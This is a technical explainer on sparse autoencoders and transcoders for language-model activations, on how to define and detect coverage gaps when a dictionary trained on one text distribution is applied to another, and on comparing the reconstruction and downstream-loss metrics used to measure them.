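# Detecting coverage gaps of a sparse dictionary on a new input distribution

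## Sparse dictionaries and the data they learn from

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions, learned from data, that approximates each internal state of a language model as a sum of a few of those directions. Interpretability researchers use these dictionaries to turn the long lists of numbers inside a model into short lists that a person can read. Training fits the dictionary to the model's states on some body of text, but people often then apply it to a different kind of text. For example, they may train it on web pages and use it on hospital notes or a coding agent's logs. The dictionary may work there too, or it may lack directions for much of what the model represents on the new text. Telling these two cases apart requires some understanding of how training determines which directions a dictionary contains.

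### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer produces a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, called an activation. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each token has a vector called the residual stream that is passed from layer to layer. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Each module takes the stream as input and adds its output to it.

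Interpretability researchers want to know which concepts an activation represents. Much of their work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that the activation's length along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Under the superposition hypothesis, models also represent many more concepts than their activations have dimensions. A space of 2,000 dimensions has room for only 2,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but two random directions in it are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. A model can therefore use many more than 2,000 directions with little interference, provided that only a few of the concepts are present at once.

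Neither hypothesis has been proven. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count the success of simple linear classifiers on activations as evidence for a weak version of the first, in which some concepts are directions and others are not. The evidence for superposition is weaker. It is usually that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes that interpretation. Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main function. If that is right, people can study many MLP neurons without a dictionary. They would still need a method for finding directions in the residual stream, because no operation in the network gives its individual coordinates a special role.

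### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The usual method is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two parts. Let $x$ be an activation with $D$ entries, and let the dictionary have $M$ latents, each with its own direction $d_i$, where $M$ is larger than $D$ and often many times larger. The encoder computes one number per latent:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A latent is active on a token, or fires, when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions plus a constant vector:

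$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

With more latents than dimensions, exact reconstruction would be easy and uninformative if every latent could be active at once. Training therefore has to keep most of them at zero. The justification for this, as *Position* (2025) puts it in arguing for SAEs as a tool of discovery, is that a whole dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence contains very few. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following loss on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's mid-sized model:

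$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2 \Big]$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$, training could lower the penalty while leaving the reconstruction unchanged, by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long.

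The expectation $\mathbb{E}_x$ in the loss averages over the activations in the training data. The inputs that produce those activations are the source distribution. The loss does not include the target distribution, which consists of the inputs on which somebody now wants to use the dictionary.

Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active per token. The L1 penalty controls L0 only indirectly. Because it penalises the size of activations, it also pushes them below their proper value even when a concept is clearly present, an effect called shrinkage. Later variants change how training enforces sparsity.

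A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each token. Every token therefore gets the same number of latents, regardless of how much there is to represent. BatchTopK relaxes this by fixing only the average number over a batch of tokens. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$, sets outputs below it to zero, and leaves larger ones unchanged. Its usual penalty is the number of active latents, which has no useful gradient, so training relies on an approximate one. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU gave the best reconstruction at equal sparsity, but warn that such gains do not reliably carry over to downstream tasks.

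A TopK dictionary activates $k$ latents on every token, however unusual the input, so its L0 cannot be used to detect a change of distribution. The number of active latents can vary from input to input with JumpReLU, and also with BatchTopK, which uses a fixed threshold after training.

Transcoders have the same form but a different job. An SAE rebuilds the vector it receives. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

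$$h^{\mathrm{out}} \approx b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h^{\mathrm{in}})\, d_i$$

It is a sparse approximation of a computation, which makes it useful for tracing how concepts in one layer produce those in the next. Its training loss is also an average over a source distribution, so the argument about training data below applies to both kinds of dictionary.

### Why frequency decides what a dictionary contains

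Suppose latent $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of source tokens and lowers the loss on those tokens by $g_i$ on average, after accounting for the sparsity penalty. Removing this latent, with everything else unchanged, would raise the training loss by $p_i g_i$. A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so the loss is lowest when they are the ones with the largest $p_i g_i$.

Suppose a concept occurs once in ten million tokens, and a dedicated latent would remove an error worth 10% of the activations' variance each time. That latent would reduce the average error by one hundred-millionth of the variance. Now suppose another latent makes a refinement worth 0.1% of the variance to something that occurs once in a thousand tokens. It would reduce the average error by one millionth of the variance, a hundred times as much. So a dictionary can end up with many latents for fine distinctions among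 common things and none for a rare one. Templeton and colleagues observed such fine distinctions when a single latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary corresponded to eleven more specific ones in their largest.

Rarity also slows learning. The gradient of the squared error with respect to direction $d_i$ is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[f_i(x)(x-\hat{x})]$. Tokens on which the latent is inactive contribute zero, so the gradient is proportional to $p_i$. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a different update rule removes this dependence and gives rare and common concepts the same local learning rate. Its method, which also replaces the encoder, was tested on how well single latents detect labelled concepts. It needed only about 6 million training tokens to match public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 model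 that had used 8 billion. Some of the difficulty with rare concepts therefore comes from the usual training method. But the product $p_i g_i$ is a property of the loss, so a different optimiser doesn't change it, and no optimiser can recover a concept that never occurs in the data.

Experiments with known concepts fit the argument. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that builds artificial activations from chosen concepts, gives those concepts steeply unequal frequencies because concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. It notes that very rare concepts are hard to learn and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on bird photographs had no dedicated latent for purple underparts, a trait that very few of the photographs contain.

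In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. To test whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a prompt that named the concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what each one responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. The test may undercount somewhat because it misses latents ranked below the top five, but the gap between the model's knowledge and the dictionary's coverage is wide.

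They then compared whether a concept had its own latent with how often its word occurred in a stand-in for the training data, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). Concepts with frequent words nearly always had a latent, and those with rare words did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents (those that still fire). The largest dictionary had about 12 million alive latents, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents to have an even chance of its own latent.

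That estimate extrapolates by nearly two orders of magnitude, and the dictionary needed in practice could be larger still. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, and if the same share died at the larger scale, a billion alive latents would take almost three billion in all. However, some of the latents counted as dead may just fire rarely. The researchers called a latent dead if it stayed silent over a sample of ten million tokens, and a latent that fires on average once per ten million tokens has a 37% chance of doing that.

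Under the rule, a drug name that appears once in 100 million tokens of web text would probably have no latent in the 34-million dictionary. The same name might appear once in a thousand tokens in the notes of a clinic that prescribes the drug. If the rule also held for those notes, a dictionary trained on them would have a good chance of including the name with only a few thousand alive latents.

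It is not certain that the rule carries over. Templeton and colleagues note that their SAE training data closely resembled Sonnet's own training data, so they could not separate the effect of a concept's frequency in one from its frequency in the other. The model may represent rare concepts poorly, leaving little for an SAE to find. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, come closer to an answer because they kept the model fixed and changed only the dictionary. They trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20 percentage points more of the activations' variance than public dictionaries of the same size trained on broad text, and they contained latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. So the dictionary's own training data matters considerably, whatever the model's training contributes.

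Frequency is not the only factor that determines which concepts an SAE learns. Barez and colleagues note that two SAEs with the same data and design but different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents, and that the rare ones vary most, so which rare concepts an SAE learns is partly due to chance. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyse concepts that vary along several dimensions at once. In one regime of their model, such concepts cause an SAE to learn far fewer concepts than it has latents, which would make enlarging the dictionary less effective. They leave open whether real SAEs are in that regime.

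A dictionary's coverage depends on which concepts occur together in the source data, as well as how often each occurs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if two concepts always appear together, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. One latent for the pair can reconstruct the data as well as two. If the target data contains one concept without the other, that latent will misrepresent it, even though both concepts were common in training.

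However, some evidence suggests that dictionaries transfer well. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on text alone, yet its latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of the bridge. Latents for Python syntax transferred in part to Java, though not to the more distant Haskell. A missing latent also need not mean missing information. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to pick out New York City. A target distribution that looks very different from the source may therefore pose no problem, so people have to measure coverage.

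### Dictionaries in late 2026

Most people who use a dictionary did not train it. Public collections now cover Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, and anyone who downloads a dictionary also inherits the distribution it was trained on. Barez and colleagues see exploration as the natural use of dictionaries, to find out which concepts a model represents when nobody has a list. When the concept is already known, they consider classifiers built from labelled examples more direct. SAEs are still being developed, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 include a project on SAEs that work with averages over a conversational turn.

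Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both lowered their expectations of full decomposition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes the Google DeepMind interpretability team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating misbehaviour and monitoring activations for reasoning that a model does not write down.

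Some of the interest in sparse dictionaries has moved to tools that describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

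Researchers still use dictionaries to trace computations, replacing MLPs with transcoders that write to several later layers. Barez and colleagues caution that the reported fidelity of these replacements was measured on short sequences from the transcoders' training data, and that the replacements have not been tested adequately on other distributions.

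## What counts as a coverage gap

A dictionary may reconstruct hospital notes badly because it lacks latents for what they contain, or because the notes are hard to reconstruct even for a dictionary trained only on them. The error can be equally high in both cases, but training on hospital notes would help much only in the first. A definition of a coverage gap therefore has to compare the dictionary with one whose training data included the target distribution.

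### Excess error

Let $\mathrm{Err}_T(d)$ be the average squared reconstruction error of dictionary $d$ on target activations. The coverage gap of a dictionary $S$ is its excess error:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_T(S) = \mathrm{Err}_T(S) - \min_{d}\, \mathrm{Err}_T(d)$$

The minimum is over dictionaries of the same kind, with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. Dividing the gap by the variance of the target activations gives a difference in the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

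Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, split the error on new inputs into a part that depends on the dictionary and a part that depends only on the model and the inputs, which no change to the dictionary can reduce. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, call the first part a staleness penalty, the extra error from using an old dictionary where an adapted one could do better. Both papers prove their results for a simplified dictionary, a projection onto a fixed number of directions, for which linear algebra gives the best possible choice. The best sparse dictionary can't be computed this way because its training loss has many local minima, so in practice researchers use a reference dictionary trained or fine-tuned on the target instead.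 Since the reference is probably not the best possible, the measured gap tends to understate the true one.

### A toy example

Suppose a model's activations contain three concepts with orthogonal directions. Each concept is either absent or present with strength 3, independently of the others. The first two are each present on half of all tokens, and the third is present on 1% of source tokens and 20% of target tokens. A dictionary has one latent for each of the first two concepts and none for the third.

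A concept present on a fraction $p$ of tokens contributes a variance of $9p(1-p)$. Each time the third concept is present, the dictionary misses a vector of length 3, giving a squared error of 9, so the average squared error is $9p$.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the first two concepts | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Variance from the third concept | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| Average squared error | 0.09 | 1.80 |
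| FVU | 2.0% | 30.3% |

The unexplained share of the variance rises about fifteenfold because the target has twenty times as many tokens with the third concept. The dictionary has not changed, and its error on each such token is 9 in both columns.

The coverage gap, however, is much smaller than 30%. The reconstructions of any two-latent dictionary lie in a plane, so the best such a dictionary can do on the target is to leave out the direction with the least variance, which is still the third concept. A two-latent reference dictionary would therefore have no latent for that concept either. Its only advantage would be a better constant vector, which adds the third concept's average strength of 0.6 to every reconstruction and lowers the error from 1.80 to 1.44. The gap is the difference between these errors, 0.36, or 6 percentage points of FVU.

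Suppose the dictionary also has a third latent, which learned to represent a fourth concept that is present on 5% of source tokens and never on the target. The FVU on both distributions is almost unchanged. But a three-latent reference would use its third latent for the third concept and reconstruct the target perfectly, so the gap is now the full 30 points. An FVU of 30% can therefore occur with a small gap or a large one, depending on what else the dictionary's latents could have represented.

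Equal sparsity has to mean that both dictionaries have the same limit on active latents per token, such as at most three. In this example, the old dictionary activates 1.0 latents per target token on average and the reference activates 1.2, because the reference also covers the third concept. Requiring the reference to average 1.0 would penalise it for that extra coverage.

### What excess error leaves out

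The gap excludes anything that both the source dictionary and the reference miss. That part still matters to someone who wants to read everything the model represents in a hospital note. Some of it is nonlinear error that no simple change to the dictionary removes.

The gap is also an average over tokens, so it would barely change if a dictionary lacked a latent for one rare but important direction, such as the one a chat model uses to represent refusal.

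A small reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee useful latents. Gupte and colleagues trained two models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, for five rounds on the models' own generated text, and trained control copies on real text. SAEs made for the original models reconstructed the self-trained models' activations progressively worse than the controls'. Fine-tuning the SAEs removed most of that difference. On Pythia, however, the best one, two or five latents still predicted labelled concepts worse than in the control after fine-tuning, while a classifier using all the latents did about as well as in the control. The information was still there, but spread over more latents. Gemma showed no such lasting loss, and each model had only one training run per condition, so it is hard to say how common the effect is. In their linear analysis, it can happen because rotating the directions within the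 subspace they span leaves the reconstruction unchanged but mixes up what each direction represents.

### Six situations that look alike

Failing to find a latent on the target distribution, or finding high error there, may indicate any of six situations.

| Situation | Excess error? | Would more target data help the dictionary? |
|---|---|---|
| No latent for the concept | Yes, if the reference has one | Yes, if the concept is common enough in the target |
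| Concept split over many latents | Little or none | No |
| Direction fits, but the encoder does not fire | Sometimes | Partly |
| Structure that is no sparse sum of directions | Often little, because the reference has the same trouble | It can lower the error without recovering the structure |
| The model itself lacks the concept | None | No |
| The model has changed, not the inputs | Yes | Yes, if the activations come from the new model |

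The London boroughs for which Templeton and colleagues found no latent probably belong in the first row, since text about London would mention them far more often than the training data does.

A concept split across several latents is easy to mistake for one that has no latent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) searched Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2 for latents that detect a word's first letter. One SAE had separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", but no single latent for words starting with either. To detect such cases, they trained classifiers on the best latent, then the best two, and so on. A jump in accuracy when the second latent is added is a sign of a split. More data is unlikely to reverse splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger SAEs, besides adding concepts that smaller ones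 lacked, may learn narrower, composed latents to improve sparsity. By the frequency argument, fine distinctions within a subject also become more worthwhile to learn when the target distribution is full of that subject. Some concepts have to split because they occupy several dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how, when a concept has more dimensions than the number of latents allowed per token, different examples of it end up on different sets of latents.

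The third situation has two causes. One is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found in every language-model SAE they tested. In one of the Gemma SAEs, a latent fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its direction contained a small component of "starts with S", and it fired strongly enough to supply about as much of that component as the first latent would have. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption because one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two, and the reconstruction can still be perfect. Excess error can therefore miss absorption entirely, and anyone using the first latent as a detector gets false negatives. A shortage of data does not seem to be the cause, since absorption also occurred in a toy dictionary trained on 100 million activations with only four concepts, and varying the size and sparsity of real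 SAEs did not eliminate it.

The other cause is that the encoder only approximates the best sparse combination of directions. With the directions fixed, an iterative algorithm such as FISTA can search for the best combination for each activation separately. An SAE's encoder instead uses a single linear step and a threshold. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder cannot always find the best combination, even where sparse-recovery theory guarantees that a unique one exists. Researchers call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

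Running the search on a trained dictionary helps distinguish a bad encoder from bad directions. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond SAEs* on artificial data with known directions. One SAE's learned directions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true ones, and the search raised its explained variance from 66% to 89%. Another SAE had mostly wrong directions, with an average cosine of 0.23, and the search raised its explained variance by only about two points (from 40% to 43%, both rounded). A large improvement on target tokens would suggest that the directions are good and the encoder is the problem.

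Failures on new combinations of familiar concepts can come from an SAE's dictionary as well as its encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by withholding certain pairs of concepts during training. Replacing the encoder with a search for the sparse code did not fix the failures, because the SAEs' learned directions were substantially wrong. The same search recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true directions. The problem persisted across training-set sizes, which suggests that data containing the new combinations would help more than extra data of the old kind.

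Some structure in activations is not a sparse sum of directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations for ages, temperatures and colours lie on smooth curves and surfaces. An SAE can represent such a surface with a small group of latents that spans the space containing it, or with many latents that each cover one patch. The SAEs in the study mixed the two approaches, and the surface was rarely visible in any single latent. Training on more target data can add patches and so reduce the error, but someone still has to group these local detectors together afterwards.

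If the model lacks a concept, the activations contain nothing for a latent to reconstruct, and only further training of the model could add it. The standard check is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. If the probe detects the concept and the latents do not, the gap is in the dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) assembled 113 datasets for testing classifiers built on latents. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that interference from other concepts can prevent any linear classifier from reliably reading a concept that the model stores linearly. For a million concepts of which 100 are active at once, they calculate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000, while most models have a few thousand.

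Finally, people often apply a dictionary to a fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that SAEs trained on base models worked nearly as well on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not on Gemma v1 2B. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that activations before and after fine-tuning had very high cosine similarity, but the latents active on them diverged significantly. Running both versions of the model on the same text helps show whether a gap comes from the change in the model or from the inputs. If the error rises only with the new version, collecting more hospital notes and running them through the old one will not help.

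### Dictionaries from different seeds

Coverage is hard to define as having a latent for each concept in the target, because training does not produce a stable set of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. The latents of two SAEs were paired one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, and 42% between smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M.

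By the checklist standard, each Llama SAE would fail to cover 70% of the latents its counterpart learned from the same text. Some of these unshared latents had clear meanings.

Excess error is much less sensitive to the seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared, using a looser test that compared only decoder directions. About half the latents reappeared in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none. Removing the unstable latents did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's next-token loss, even when the researchers removed four of them for every stable one because they fire less often. The unstable latents also spanned much the same subspace in every run, which suggests that the SAEs learned different directions within the same subspace. Even after 10 billion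 training tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable.

Researchers disagree about how much of this instability better training could remove. Choi and colleagues partly blame the encoder. Their method, which uses the per-activation search throughout training, made directions 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE designs. Bhalla and colleagues think some instability is unavoidable, since a curved surface can be cut into patches in many equally good ways. Both could be right. Either way, a gap no larger than the difference between two reference dictionaries trained with different seeds is not evidence of missing coverage.

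### What each architecture assumes

A dictionary and a reference with the same architecture can miss the same concepts, so comparing them won't reveal those gaps. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that each architecture suits concepts of a certain shape. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest, because each latent fires on one side of such a boundary. TopK SAEs assume that concepts differ in angle and that they all need about the same number of dimensions.

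On artificial clusters, no latent in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs picked out a concept that a flat boundary couldn't separate from the others, and TopK SAEs had high error on concepts with more than $k$ dimensions. SpaDE, an SAE proposed in the same work, handled both kinds of concept. Its latents fire according to distance from learned points, and the number of active latents can vary. The other tests of SpaDE used a small transformer trained on formal languages and an image model, so how much these mismatches matter in large language models is an open question.

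Let $R$ be the reference dictionary and $R'$ the best dictionary of some other architecture with the same size and average L0. The error on the target then has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Err}_T(S) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Err}_T(S) - \mathrm{Err}_T(R)}_{\text{coverage gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Err}_T(R) - \mathrm{Err}_T(R')}_{\text{architecture}} + \mathrm{Err}_T(R')$$

Training on target data can reduce only the first part. Suppose a TopK dictionary with $k = 32$ is applied to text in which many concepts need 50 dimensions and the remaining tokens need very few. Both the dictionary and a TopK reference trained on the same text will have high error, so the coverage gap will be close to zero, even though a design that used fewer latents on simple tokens and more on complicated ones could do much better.

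## Reconstruction error and downstream loss on a new domain

The coverage gap is a difference between two errors, so measuring it requires choosing an error measure. Some measures compare the reconstruction with the activation. Others put the reconstruction back into the model and record how much the model's predictions change. Both kinds are easy to compute because they need only the model, the dictionary and some target text. But either kind can rise or fall on a new domain for reasons unrelated to coverage, and different measures sometimes give conflicting results.

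### Distance from the activation

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Its size depends on how long the activations are, which varies enormously. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, note that activation lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and modules. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) corrects for this:

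$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. The denominator is the variance, which is the error from predicting $\bar{x}$ for every token, so a dictionary with an FVU of 1 does no better than that constant prediction. Explained variance is one minus the FVU.

Suppose a dictionary has an MSE of 5 on source activations whose variance is 20, and an MSE of 8 on target activations whose variance is 40. The MSE is 60% higher on the target, but the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is lower, at 20% instead of 25%. The dictionary therefore does worse on the target by MSE but better by FVU.

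Neither number is enough to tell whether the dictionary covers the target. The extra 20 units of variance might all lie along one direction that the dictionary reconstructs perfectly, such as one that separates two common types of document. The error of 8 would then fall entirely on the other 20 units, leaving 40% of them unexplained, compared with 25% on the source. Conversely, if the target text is repetitive, the variance shrinks and the FVU can rise even if the dictionary's errors are no larger.

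A few unusually long activations can distort the FVU in a similar way. If one token in a hundred has an activation ten times as long as the others, those rare tokens account for about half of the total squared length. A dictionary that reconstructs them almost perfectly can have an FVU of about 20% while leaving about 40% unexplained on the other tokens. This happens with chat models, which put a fixed string of tokens before each user message. Lieberum and colleagues left those tokens out when training SAEs on a chat model, partly because their activations are much longer than the rest.

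### Effect on the model's predictions

A dictionary could make large errors in directions that the model ignores, or small errors in directions that it depends on. To find out, researchers run the model on some text, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction at every token, and let the later layers continue from there. The average next-token loss under this replacement is the spliced loss, $L_{\mathrm{spl}}$. The model's ordinary loss on the same text is the clean loss, $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$. The difference between them is the delta loss:

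$$\Delta L = L_{\mathrm{spl}} - L_{\mathrm{clean}}$$

It is hard to say whether a delta loss of 0.4 is large, so many papers compare it with the damage from removing the activation altogether. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replaces the activation with zeros, which gives an ablated loss $L_{\mathrm{abl}}$, and reports the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{spl}} - L_{\mathrm{clean}}}{L_{\mathrm{abl}} - L_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

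A dictionary that always outputs zero scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. *C²R* (2026) points out that the score can exceed 100% when the model predicts the text better with the reconstruction than with its own activation.

Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 and the ablated loss is 12.0. A dictionary with a spliced loss of 3.4 recovers 95.6% of the loss, and one with a spliced loss of 3.5 recovers 94.4%. The second dictionary increases the loss by one quarter more than the first (0.5 versus 0.4), but the scores differ by only about one percentage point. The ablated loss is so high that any reasonable dictionary scores well. The scores also depend on the choice of ablation. If replacing the activation with its mean gave an ablated loss of only 7.0, the same two dictionaries would score 90.0% and 87.5%.

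The problem is worst in the residual stream, because zeroing it removes everything that the earlier layers computed. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Measured against zero ablation, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with the SAE spliced in, GPT-4's loss was about the same as that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

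GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is now mostly of historical interest, but the method still gives a more meaningful scale than loss recovered does. It requires the losses of smaller models from the same family. With an open family of models, one could make a rough version for hospital notes by finding the smaller model whose clean loss on the notes matches the larger model's spliced loss.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, still describe the rise in loss from splicing in an SAE as significant, even for SAEs trained with the language model's own gradients. They address it by fine-tuning the language model around a fixed SAE. Any resulting improvement in spliced loss comes from changing the model, so it is not evidence that the dictionary covers more.

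Both delta loss and loss recovered depend only on the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution of predictions. If $P(t)$ is the clean model's probability for token $t$ and $Q(t)$ is its probability with the reconstruction spliced in, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Suppose the clean model gives the actual next token a probability of 50% and two other tokens 40% and 10%. If splicing in the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the two other tokens, the loss on this token stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats because the distribution over the other tokens has changed.

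Researchers often normalise KL in the same way as the loss. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the version used in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations, as one minus the ratio of the KL under splicing to the KL under zero ablation. This score has the same weakness as loss recovered, because ablation changes the predictions so much that the ratio is small for almost any trained dictionary.

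If the text is sampled from the model itself, the next tokens follow $P$, so the expected delta loss is the average of $\ln P(t) - \ln Q(t)$ under $P$. This average is the KL divergence, which is never negative. On text from any other source, the expected delta loss can differ from the KL divergence and can be negative.

### Where the measures disagree

Within one family of dictionaries, reconstruction error and downstream loss usually rise and fall together. When Gao and colleagues varied the size of their SAEs at fixed L0, both delta loss and KL followed a clean power law in the MSE. The relationship differed across families, with TopK SAEs causing a lower delta loss than other designs at the same MSE. It also differs between parts of the model. In Gemma Scope, the FVU was roughly the same for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but delta loss was consistently higher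 for the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because a single module adds only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error in what later layers receive.

Delta loss and FVU can disagree more on a new domain. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to responses written by the chat version. The delta loss was almost as small as with SAEs trained on the chat version's own activations, but the FVU differed more between the two sets of SAEs. The researchers speculate that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses old concepts and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. Missing the new concepts would raise the FVU but hardly change the loss. Delta loss alone is therefore not enough to check whether an SAE captures what a chat model represents about its user.

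They also found that splicing in the base model's SAE sometimes lowered the loss on users' messages. They attribute this to chat training, which teaches a model to write good responses but gives it no reason to predict what users write. The responses were sampled from the chat model's own unmodified probabilities, so their expected delta loss is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. This doesn't apply to users' messages, which helps explain why the drop appeared there.

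*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a stronger case, in which reconstructions lowered the language model's loss. Yet with 64 active latents per token, its KL divergence was about 4.5 times that of a TopK SAE, and its normalised error was 0.24 compared with 0.13. The paper attributes these results to the method discarding parts of the activation that do not help predict the next token, which shifts probability towards the correct one. It treats the higher error and KL as expected, not as signs of a bad reconstruction. That is reasonable if the goal is to explain predictions, but for coverage the discarded parts still count as missing because the model represented them.

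| Measure | What changes it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | Any difference between the activation and its reconstruction | Whether the difference is large for this domain, and whether the model uses it |
| FVU | The same difference, relative to the variance | Growing errors in one part of the activation when the variance grows elsewhere |
| Delta loss | Errors that change the probability of the actual next token | Changes among the other tokens, and concepts with little effect on the next token |
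| Loss recovered | Delta loss, relative to the damage from ablation | Moderate differences between good dictionaries, especially in the residual stream |
| KL divergence | Any change in the predicted distribution | Concepts with little effect on the next token, and whether the change helped or hurt |

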